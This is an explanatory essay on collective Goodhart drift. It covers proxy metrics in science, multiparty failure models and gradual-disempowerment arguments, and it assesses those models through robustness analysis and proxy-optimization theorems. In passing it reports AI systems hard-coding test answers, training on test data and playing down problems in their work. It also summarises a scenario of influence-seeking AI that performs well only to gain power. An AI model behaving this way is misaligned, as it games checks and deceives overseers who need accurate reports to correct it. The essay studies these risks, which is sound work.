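# How simplifying assumptions limit models of collective Goodhart drift

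## What do models of many interacting proxy optimizers claim, and what do they leave out?

Collective Goodhart drift is the gradual divergence between what a society measures and rewards and what its members want, when many people, organisations or AI systems pursue the measure at the same time. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers in economics, cultural evolution and machine learning have modelled this effect mathematically. Writers on AI safety use the same idea to argue that people could gradually lose control of their economies and governments, without a machine rebellion or any single disaster. The models leave out a great deal, and how far they support that argument depends on how their results change when the omitted factors are included.

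### Publication counts as an example

Evolutionary biologists hired to junior posts at the French research agency CNRS had published an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite these figures as a sign of intense competition for academic jobs, in which hiring committees give great weight to the number of papers. The public wants reliable knowledge from scientists, which is much harder to count. Reliable knowledge is the goal here, meaning what people want from an institution but usually cannot measure directly. The number of papers is the proxy, the measurable quantity that committees reward instead. Goodhart drift is the growing gap between proxy and goal that results from optimizing the proxy.

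The gap can open without any fraud. Journals prefer positive results, and small studies are cheap, so a laboratory can run many of them and publish whichever happen to be positive. It will publish more than a laboratory that runs a few large studies, and more of its findings will be false. If the prolific laboratory's students get the jobs, other laboratories have reason to copy it, and a careful scientist who refuses may leave the profession. The drift is then collective because it comes from many optimizers that compete, copy or depend on one another.

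Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, models the collective case with simple algebra. Each agent *i* raises its own metric, *x_i*, without seeing the others' metrics. Every agent's goal equals *a* + Σ*x_i* while the sum is at most a threshold *T*, and *a* − Σ*x_i* once the sum exceeds it. If *T* is 10 and each agent adds 2, five agents bring the goal to *a* + 10. A sixth raises the sum to 12 and the goal drops to *a* − 12, although every agent's own metric looks as good as before and no agent could have crossed the threshold alone. Manheim gives two examples, overfishing across several regions and the erosion of statistical rigour in academia. The algebra shows that a group can cause a failure that none of its members could cause separately, but it assumes the threshold and does not establish whether academia has one or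 where it lies.

Language models have since made papers much easier to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 and used the wording of abstracts to detect probable AI assistance. Authors who adopted the tools then posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than comparable authors who did not. Complex prose, which had been a proxy for quality, also stopped working as one in AI-assisted papers. It went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for those papers, but a higher chance for papers written without AI. The study does not establish cause, since scientists who were about to write more may have been more likely to adopt the tools. Acceptance by reviewers is also only a proxy for quality.

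Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found few breaks in trend across science as a whole. They analysed 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. The frequency of some words jumped after 2022 (796 of the 14,484 they tracked), but lexical diversity showed no significant change of slope, and most trends in the structure and subject matter of papers continued. These are measurements of text, and a paper with an ordinary structure can still report a false finding. So there is fairly good evidence that AI users produce more of the proxy, but much weaker evidence about the goal.

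### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms.

- Regressional: selection on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the scientists with the most papers are in part the luckiest ones.
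- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a committee that knows how to read a list of 20 papers meets a candidate with 200.
- Causal: the regulator (whoever is using the proxy) intervenes in a way that breaks the link, as a university does if it orders its staff to split every project into three papers.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the proxy, a possibility that researchers demonstrated, according to Smaldino and McElreath, by posting six fake papers that cited their own work and watching their citation scores on Google Scholar climb.

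The regressional mechanism is the simplest to write down. Let the proxy be *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the goal, and suppose that goal and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. For a given *M*, the expected value of *G* is then half of *M*. A candidate who scores 10 on the proxy is worth 5 on average, and one who scores 20 is worth 10. The committee does better by picking the higher scorer, even though the gap between proxy and goal doubles from 5 to 10, so the gap can grow while the goal rises.

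A model's answer can also depend on the distributions it assumes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports earlier work finding that hard optimization remains useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, meaning very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal, but mostly selects errors when those are more common. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which compares cases from neuroscience, economics and ecology, likewise argues that rewarding an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that makes it a worse guide, but that the failure is often only partial.

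### From metrics to AI and loss of control

Goodhart effects grow with optimization power, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider them especially important for AI. Small Goodhart effects are already common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists current systems that write the expected answers to software tests directly into the code, train on the test data, or play down problems in their work, all of which raise the score without accomplishing the task. A developer who notices can often fix the test. The larger worry is about Goodhart effects across whole societies, and two accounts have shaped the discussion of it.

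*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over short periods from goals that are not. Trial and error can find a message that persuades a voter, but not one that helps the voter work out which candidate would be better for the country, because there is no quick signal of success for the second task. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the advantage of easily measured goals. Companies pursuing profit end up manipulating customers, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Christiano writes that people will cope "for a while" by noticing the problems and improving the proxies. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning and need their own trial and error, aimed at their own measurable targets. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong,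 partly because people really will be getting richer for some time.

The second half of Christiano's scenario adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training could select for them, since such a system would score well for as long as doing so helped it gain influence. A war or natural disaster might then set off many automated failures at once, from which people could not recover. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce these systems, but the slow decline in the first half of his scenario does not require them.

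Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will obey. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, which has limited the damage they could do. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. The nearest comparison they offer is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes and can give its citizens less attention. If AI came to do most of the work, other governments could be in a similar position.

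Existing systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees do. One such proxy is economic output, which has tracked household welfare partly because so much of it is paid out as wages. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Without those wages, output could grow while households became poorer. That would be an extremal failure, in which the proxy keeps rising but its relationship to household welfare has changed.

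Kulveit and colleagues then argue that institutions would not reliably correct one another's failures. If a government taxed AI companies and supported the people they had displaced, citizens would rely on the state for income, but it would no longer need their taxes, which would turn the economic problem into a political one. They conclude that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, though they make this case almost entirely in words. The paper's only model curve shows wages rising during automation and then collapsing. It is an illustration based on existing economic simulations and includes no term for political control.

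### Four families of models

In incentive models, agents know how they will be scored and respond as well as they can. An agent with features *x* chooses new features *x′* to maximize the value of the resulting score minus the cost of the change, *v*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*). That choice is its best response, the action with the highest payoff given what everyone else is doing. A job applicant who learns that the screening software counts certain keywords will add them until one more isn't worth the effort. Some incentive models have only one optimizer. In Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, an AI agent maximizes a reward that omits part of what its owner values.

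In selection models, agents have different habits, and the habits of those who score well on the proxy spread because these agents win more posts and more imitators. This requires no calculation by the agents. Smaldino and McElreath built such a model for science, and Oliver Braganza a more general one for competition over proxies. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), the process needs only bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, together with exploitable metrics that help people get through them.

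Models of performative prediction describe predictors that change what they predict. For example, a bank's software rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives such cases a general mathematical form, in which *D*(θ) is the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining chooses the next parameters, θ_(t+1), to minimize the average error on data from *D*(θ_t). A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model back. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes this feedback loop as unavoidable in real learning systems. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, contrasts incentive models, which specify each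 agent's utility function, with performative prediction, which relies on assumptions about how smoothly the data respond. Stability concerns only accuracy, so the bank's software could be stable and predict every default correctly even if the bank's own interest rates cause many of them.

Dynamical models of human oversight follow a few society-wide quantities through time. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, tracks human decision-making capacity *C*, meaning the ability of institutions to contest and modify what AI systems recommend:

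*C*_(t+1) = *C*_t · (1 − δ*D*_t − α · 1[*C*_t unused])

Here *D*_t is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI without human deliberation, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is an additional loss in years when the capacity lies idle. The bracketed term equals 1 in those years and 0 otherwise. In another equation, delegation rises as capacity falls and as attention-grabbing crises become more prominent. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09 per year, so an institution that delegated everything and let its skills lie idle would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year. The research group EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* instead tracks competing pools of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour.

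### What the models hold fixed

An idealization is an assumption that modellers know to be false and make anyway, to keep a model simple or solvable. Six of them recur in this literature. In the example of scientific publishing they look like this:

- The proxy never changes. Committees count papers in the first year and still count them, by the same rule, in the fiftieth.
- The environment is stationary, meaning that its rules and statistical relations stay fixed during optimization. No new software comes along to halve the cost of writing a paper.
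- Agents are fully rational or merely myopic. A fully rational scientist works out the most profitable mix of large and small studies; a myopic one reacts to this year's job market and ignores what the reaction will do to next year's.
- The outcome is an equilibrium, a state that nothing in the model tends to leave. The modeller describes where universities end up once everyone has adjusted, and skips the decades in between.
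- Nobody corrects errors. No journal starts to demand larger samples and no ministry rewrites its funding formula.
- Modellers choose the parameters instead of measuring them. The cost of running a sloppy study is whatever number seems reasonable.

The table gives the usual form of each family.

| Idealization | Incentive models | Selection models | Performative prediction | Models of human oversight |
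|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy | Yes; agents face a given scoring rule | Yes; the same kind of success always pays | Partly; the predictor changes, but its measure of error stays the same | Yes; attention drives decisions throughout |
| Stationary environment | Yes | Yes, apart from the changing mix of habits | Partly; data respond to the predictor, by a fixed rule | Yes; rates of erosion stay constant |
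| Rational or myopic agents | Fully rational | Neither; agents inherit or copy habits | Retraining is myopic; the people behind the data have no explicit motives | Myopic institutions |
| Outcome at equilibrium | Yes | Often no; simulations follow the path | Yes; the stable point | Partly; a long-run limit and a simulated path |
| No correction | Usually | Partly; some models include replication of studies | Partly; retraining corrects predictions and leaves the goal alone | Yes in Sahoo's equation for capacity |
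| Chosen parameters | Yes | Mostly | Theorems state conditions; measurement is a separate task | Partly; Sahoo borrows rates from other settings |

Some papers differ from these entries. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes versions with several competing predictors, with network effects, and with users who lose trust after bad predictions. Hardt allows the predictor's influence to vary over time. Sahoo's rates have some empirical basis because they come from research on outsourcing, privatization and the decay of unused skills, but none of these studies observed a government that had handed its decisions to advanced AI.

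### The chain of inference

It takes several steps to get from a hiring committee's imperfect metric to people losing control of their society. Loss of control here means that people can no longer notice and reverse a bad outcome, which is different from the bad outcome itself.

1. The proxy differs from the goal. Modellers assume this, and hardly anyone disputes it.
2. Optimizing the proxy widens the gap. Modellers derive this, given assumptions about errors or about what the proxy omits.
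3. The goal itself declines. Modellers derive this only with a further ingredient, such as Manheim's threshold or very large errors in the proxy.
4. Competition or copying keeps everyone optimizing. Incentive and selection models can derive this while the proxy stays fixed. One possible result is lock-in, a stable state that participants know serves the goal poorly but cannot leave individually.
5. Failure in one institution spreads to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this in words. Sahoo asserts it for the economy, politics and culture, but the two equations contain a single capacity and a single level of delegation, with no separate terms for the three.
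6. Correction falls behind. Christiano predicts this without a model of how fast people repair proxies or how fast the proxies decay.
7. People lose control for good. Here the models mostly assume what the argument needs.

A simple model can show that drift is possible and often show its direction, but the size of the drift depends on numbers that few of these models take from measurement. Whether drift ever becomes irreversible depends heavily on what the modeller allows people to do about it. Sahoo's equation for capacity allows very little, because the factor that multiplies *C*_t can never exceed 1, so capacity can hold steady or fall but cannot rise. Training new officials or taking a decision back from the software could slow the loss by lowering *D*_t, but could not restore capacity that an institution had already lost. Most of the conclusion about irreversibility is therefore built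 into the equation.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the last step more cautiously. It argues that people could keep their formal authority while losing their effective influence, but only if they had also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it, and that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead there. A hospital that relies on software for every drug dose, for example, is still in control as long as its pharmacists can recognise a wrong dose and its managers can replace the software.

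## How can one tell whether a conclusion depends on an idealization?

A false assumption does not by itself discredit a model. J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, the pioneers of population genetics, all assumed a constant environment although they knew that environments change. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that the assumption was harmless for that purpose, because a selective advantage that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 has an effect between those of the two constant values. Biologists who later asked how species adapt to changing conditions could not make the same assumption.

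A model of scientific publishing with a fixed hiring rule may be good enough for asking whether careless laboratories outcompete careful ones, but it cannot predict what happens when committees change the rule. It is often much less obvious whether an assumption matters, so researchers have to change it and see whether the result changes. This is called robustness analysis, and philosophers of science disagree about how much it can show.

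### Convenience and isolation

Modellers introduce some idealizations because they cannot solve the realistic equations. They solve simpler ones and hope to put the detail back when mathematics or computers improve. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg calls this Galilean idealization, after Galileo, who wanted to study bodies falling without air resistance but could only reduce it.

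Other idealizations isolate a cause. Boyle's law treats gas molecules as if they never collided. At low pressure the collisions make no difference to how the gas behaves, so including them would not change the predictions. Weisberg calls this minimalist idealization, and scientific progress gives no reason to remove it. His remaining category is the use of several incompatible models together. The US National Weather Service does this because the combination forecasts better than any single model. Rohwer and Rice (2013) summarise this scheme in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* and add a category for models of purely hypothetical situations.

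Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, sort assumptions by their purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the modeller believes in, such as hiring committees rewarding paper counts. Isolating assumptions exclude other influences, such as audits of the laboratories. (Kuorikoski and colleagues call these Galilean, but Weisberg uses that word for simplifications made for convenience.) Tractability assumptions, such as normally distributed errors, are there only to make the mathematics work.

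If drift disappears when a modeller replaces normal errors with some equally arbitrary distribution, the result was probably an artefact of the mathematics. If it disappears when the modeller adds audits, the claim about unaudited science still stands, and the modeller has learned that audits matter. Kuorikoski and colleagues regard only the first kind of failure as a problem for the model. But real institutions have some audits, so the second kind matters just as much for anyone forecasting what will happen to them.

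### Levins's case for robustness analysis

Levins argued that a fully realistic model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure, and that nobody could interpret the solution. Biologists therefore have to simplify, but then they cannot be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result is relatively free of the details of any one model.

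Levins's example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats. Another had a continuous range of environments and a fixed total fitness for the species to spread across them. Both models ignored genetics, so he added a third with a single gene in two variants. All three supported the claim.

He also gave an example of a result that failed. In the standard equation for population growth,

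d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*,

The logistic equation, d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), describes a population of size *x*, where *r* is its intrinsic rate of increase and *K* is the number that the environment can support. Biologists had derived from it that a high *r* leads to a smaller average population. Levins pointed out that adding a term −*px*, for deaths from outside predators, can reverse this conclusion. The population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which increases with *r*. He compared relying on a result that depends on such an omission to examining a map under a microscope, where one sees only the fibres of the paper.

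### Is agreement among false models evidence?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models proves little. If one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all imply is true. But modellers normally know that every model is false, or do not know whether any is true, so the agreement may only reflect something the models have in common. Orzack and Sober pointed out that every model in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population implies an infinite population, although no real population is infinite.

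Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that a robust result can be false, but they object that Orzack and Sober treat each model as wholly true or false, when a model can have parts of both kinds. Economists may have good evidence that goods are costly to transport but none for any particular formula for the cost. If a result follows under several formulas, it more probably comes from the cost itself. People who already believe the substantial assumptions, such as costly transport, then have more reason to believe the result, but people who doubt those assumptions do not. Kuorikoski and colleagues consider the infinite population a poor counterexample because it is a mathematical convenience, not something that natural selection could cause.

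Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, put a similar reply in logical form. Let *C* be the part that all the models share, and *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on the parts that differ. If *C* together with each *V* implies the result *R*, and the *V*s cover every admissible alternative, then *C* alone implies *R*, and the result does not depend on the false assumptions. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) defends robustness analysis on the same ground, but notes that modellers can only sometimes cover all the possibilities. This is easy when there are only two, such as laboratories that share their data and laboratories that do not, but there is no complete list of the ways in which people might respond to a failing institution.

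When the list of alternative assumptions is incomplete, the argument depends on the alternatives being independent. Independence is hard to define here, because whether a result follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of mathematics, not chance. Kuorikoski and colleagues define it in terms of what the modeller knows, so that two assumptions are independent if there is no reason to think that an error caused by one would also be caused by the other. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) argues that the probabilistic independence they need is unattainable, and that even a revised argument fails in most cases. If Harris is right, agreement among ten models does not justify a tenfold increase in confidence, or any increase one could calculate. A failed test does not require independence, because a result that disappears after a single change depended on whatever the modeller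 changed.

In geographical economics, some conclusions have survived a change of assumptions and others have not. Paul Krugman's 1991 model has two regions, and industry gathers in one of them when transport is cheap, economies of scale are large and firms have strong market power. For convenience, Krugman represented transport costs as the loss of part of every shipment in transit. Later economists used ordinary transport costs and different consumer preferences, and industry still gathered. Krugman's model also implied that a small change could suddenly tip the economy from dispersion to concentration, and that a temporary shock could have permanent effects. These results were more fragile. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, the transition became gradual in a model with congestion or with differences between firms, and another version kept the sudden tipping but lost the permanent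 effects. A warning that a society will reach a point of no return is a claim of this more fragile kind.

### Assumptions that all the models share

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova warned in 2011 that modellers often take their alternative assumptions from the same set of modelling tools. Comparing models that share an assumption does not test that assumption, however many models are compared. One of their examples is Henry Horn's model of how the mix of trees in a forest changes. Horn checked whether his result depended on the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he left other false assumptions unchanged. Odenbaugh adds in *Robustness Redux* that any assumption replacing an idealization is either true, in which case robustness analysis was unnecessary, or another idealization.

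Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that every model keeps some false assumptions, so a standard that requires removing them all would rule out every model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, also argue that philosophers have set too strict a standard for checking idealizations, and they describe less demanding procedures from physics. But Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that robustness analysis cannot help a field that never questions its core assumptions. They give a possible example from evolutionary biology, where many models gave the same result, that selection between groups has no effect, and the philosopher William Wimsatt traced it to an assumption hidden in all of them. They doubt that economics or biology as a whole has this problem, partly because rivals have an incentive to show that one another's results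 are fragile.

In incentive models of collective Goodhart drift, agents calculate what to do, while in selection models they copy others. If both kinds of model produce drift, that is some evidence that the drift does not depend on how agents choose their behaviour. But both usually keep the proxy fixed, so their agreement is no evidence about what happens when people revise it.

### Changing a parameter and changing an equation

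*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) distinguishes tests by what the researcher changes. A parameter test changes a model's numerical values. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people who want only a third of their neighbours to be like themselves still end up in homogeneous neighbourhoods, and a researcher can check whether this holds on larger or smaller boards. A structural test changes the model's assumptions, and a representational test changes the type of model. For example, ecologists first derived the Volterra principle, that a poison harming both predators and prey increases the relative abundance of prey, from equations for whole populations, and it also appears in simulations of individual animals.

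A parameter test cannot test an assumption built into the equations. Let *C* be an institution's decision-making capacity as a fraction of its full level, and consider two equations:

*C*_(t+1) = *C*_t − δ*C*_t

*C*_(t+1) = *C*_t − δ*C*_t + ρ(1 − *C*_t)

Here δ is the fraction of capacity lost each year, and ρ is the fraction of the missing capacity that training restores. The top equation has only a loss term, so *C* falls towards zero for every δ between 0 and 1. Finding decline at every tested value of δ would therefore show only that the equation contains no way to gain capacity. Sahoo's capacity equation has the same limitation. Varying δ does show how the speed of decline changes, since capacity halves in about 8 years if δ is 0.08 and in about 34 if it is 0.02.

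With the training term, capacity settles at a fraction ρ/(δ + ρ) of its full level. If δ is 0.08, this fraction is 20% when ρ is 0.02, 50% when ρ is 0.08 and 80% when ρ is 0.32. An institution that starts below this level gains capacity, so adding the training term can change even the direction of the result.

Comparing the two equations tests more than a parameter value, even though the top equation is the bottom one with ρ set to zero. Levins answered a similar objection about population growth. He argued that although zero is a number like any other in mathematics, a zero coefficient in biology means that a process is absent, and even a very small coefficient can create a new equilibrium. Researchers also cannot vary ρ if they never wrote it into the program.

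The training term does not guarantee a substantial recovery. If ρ is 0.001, capacity settles at about 1% of its full level. The result also depends on the term's form. If only experienced officials can train new ones, the term might be ρ*C*_t(1 − *C*_t) instead, and capacity would fall to zero unless ρ were larger than δ.

A structural test can separate two conclusions of Manheim's formula for collective failure: that a group can do damage no member could do alone, and that the damage comes suddenly. With a threshold of 10, the sixth agent's 2 units made the goal drop by 22. Suppose the sudden switch is replaced with a smooth curve that peaks at the same place, *a* + *S* − *S*²/20, where *S* is the sum of the agents' metrics. The sixth agent now lowers the goal by only 0.2, and the goal does not fall below its starting value until an eleventh agent joins. The group can still do damage that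 no member could do alone, but the goal no longer collapses suddenly. If effort beyond the threshold were useless instead of harmful, the goal would level off at *a* + 10 and never decline. Varying only the threshold in the original formula would not reveal these differences.

### Four kinds of claim and the evidence each needs

A possibility claim is that drift can happen. One coherent model with plausible ingredients, or one documented case, is enough to support it. Rohwer and Rice discuss the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists used to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, and doves retreat. When an injury reduces fitness more than the prize increases it, the population settles into a mixture of the two behaviours. The model has an infinite, asexual population whose members meet in random pairs, and it describes no real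 species. It still shows that selection among individuals could produce restraint, which many biologists had thought required selection between groups. It does not show that this happened in any particular species.

Levins distinguished the direction in which one process pushes from the overall outcome. For example, rewarding paper counts might make findings less reliable while better statistical training made them more reliable. Claiming that a process pushes in a particular direction requires a result that survives structural tests and evidence that the mechanism exists. Claiming an overall outcome also requires evidence about how strong the opposing processes are. Weakening a model's idealizations can reverse the direction it predicts. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, weakened those in two well-known models of how scientists divide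 their work and, under certain conditions, got the opposite outcome.

To estimate how far drift goes, a modeller needs parameters calibrated to measurements of the system and equations that include its main processes. Sensitivity analysis, which varies the parameters but keeps the equations the same, can show which parameters most affect the answer and are therefore most worth measuring. Extra detail does not always help. Levins observed in 1993 that very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not been noticeably more precise than simpler ones, partly because complicated models can be more sensitive to errors in their parameters.

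A claim about timing needs measured rates, including the rate at which people repair the damage. Irreversibility is harder to establish because it concerns what would happen if people tried to undo the change. A model can support a claim of irreversibility only if it includes a way to recover and that recovery fails under realistic conditions. The best direct evidence would come from institutions that removed the original cause and did not recover. If universities stopped counting papers and laboratories were still running the same small studies twenty years later, that would show the damage can long outlast its cause, though not that it is permanent.

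## Does the damage persist when the proxy is revised?

A university that stops counting papers will usually start counting something else, such as citations or grant income. Most models of Goodhart drift leave out this step and keep the proxy fixed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions optimizing a fixed proxy eventually does unlimited damage, and that a person who keeps revising the proxy can avoid the damage. The paper gives exact conditions under which revision works, but it models one person and one robot rather than a society.

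### A robot that optimizes part of what people value

A state of the world in the model is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the person values. The person's utility *U* rises with every attribute, and so does *C*, which measures the resources a state uses. Only states with *C* ≤ 0 are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through the robot. The robot's instructions, which are the proxy, cover only *J* of the *L* attributes (*J* < *L*) because some are hard to measure or describe. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

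By Theorem 1, if the proxy rises with each attribute it covers and the world settles into a final state, then every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy covers. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

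Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose that every floor is zero. The best state gives each of the four attributes a value of 5, for a total of 20. The robot instead raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero, for a total of 14.14, which is about 29% below the best. With this constraint and equal weights, a proxy that covers *J* of *L* attributes always preserves a fraction √(*J*/*L*) of the best total, so the damage is limited but can be great when the proxy is narrow. The fraction is 87% for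 three attributes out of four and 10% for one out of a hundred.

The platform may end up better or worse off than it began, depending on where its attributes start. If each of the four attributes starts at 3, the total rises from 12 to 14.14. If diversity and well-being start at 6 and the other two at 3, the total falls from 18 to 14.14.

### How low can the neglected attributes fall?

Unlimited damage requires the stronger conditions of Theorem 2. For every level of utility *u*, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as *u* must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Under this condition, fully optimizing any proxy that rises with the *J* attributes it covers eventually pushes utility down to any given level *u* or lower, provided that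 the floor of some omitted attribute is below a number *B*, which depends on *u*, the proxy and the attribute. Conversely, without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

The theorem implies that sufficiently low floors would allow any given disaster, but not that a world with fixed floors becomes arbitrarily bad. The platform example cannot show this, even with lower floors, because its constraint squares diversity. A value of −3 uses as much of the budget as 3, so the robot gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Theorem 2 needs a constraint under which each further fall in an attribute frees more resources.

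*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical analysis of the model, uses such a constraint. Utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when each attribute is about 3.32. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the robot reduces it to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness reaches about 4.32 and utility drops to about −95.7. The lower floor lets the robot give up another 100 units of beauty for about 0.07 more units of happiness.

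How low the floors are in practice is an empirical question. If a platform neglects diversity, the worst outcome may be that everybody sees the same videos, but the floor is much lower for a water company that neglects the safety of its water.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. It is too weak because a person can still benefit when the floor is high. In the example with beauty, the robot's work raises the total from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts at 2 and 2. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

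Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when at least one omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, full optimization then leaves the person worse off than at the start. A university department would meet this condition if its papers had some significance and no quantity of insignificant papers could make up for losing it. For real institutions, Actual Balance is a much more plausible assumption than very low floors. But it implies only that full optimization would cause a loss, not how large the loss would be or how long it would take.

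### Revising the proxy and limiting the robot's impact

To study revision, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at everything that has happened so far and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. These interventions alone don't guarantee a good outcome. If the robot is guaranteed only to raise the proxy, it might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in revenue, so a person who wants to avoid the worst case should switch it off immediately.

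The result changes if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to pay for raising one that the proxy covers. The person then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s_i*) / (∂*C*/∂*s_i*)

On the platform, an attribute's sensitivity equals 1/(2*s_i*), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the *J* most sensitive attributes, any rise in the proxy also raises utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its present state. Before the robot moves too far from that state, the person recalculates the sensitivities and issues a new proxy.

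Suppose the platform starts with revenue at 8, engagement at 4, and diversity and well-being at 3 each, for a total of 18. The designers tell the robot to raise diversity and well-being. If it takes the resources from revenue, both reach 4, revenue falls to 7.21, and the total rises to 19.21. Three attributes are now equally scarce, but the designers can name only two. The robot might raise those two by taking resources from the third rather than from revenue, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the total is still below 20.

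Limiting the robot's impact instead requires it to hold every omitted attribute constant. The proxy is the person's utility function with those attributes fixed at their present values, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Starting from the same state, a robot that trades revenue against diversity and changes nothing else brings both to 6.12, for a total of 19.25.

Combining the two methods gives the best result. At each interval the person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best feasible state if, in addition to compactness, utility is concave and the constraint is convex (roughly, each further gain is worth less and requires giving up more). On the platform, the total rises from 18 to 19.25, then 19.77, then 19.99 over three rounds.

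| Method | What the robot must do | What the person must know | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off at once | Stop when told | Nothing | No loss and no gain |
| Limit impact | Hold all omitted attributes constant | The value of the covered attributes, given the present level of the others | Utility rises with the proxy |
| Revise at intervals | Waste nothing and change the world slowly | Which *J* attributes are most sensitive now, and how far that ranking can be trusted | Improvement until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive |
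| Do both | Hold all omitted attributes constant in each round | The most and least sensitive attributes in each round | Convergence to the best state |

The speed limit is essential. Suppose the robot is free to change omitted attributes and finishes each job before the designers check the results. They ask for revenue and engagement, and find diversity and well-being at zero. They then ask for diversity and well-being, and the robot brings those to 7.07 and the other two to zero. The total is 14.14 after every revision. The platform could pass through the best state, with a total of 20, during each change, but the designers would not see it in time to stop the robot there.

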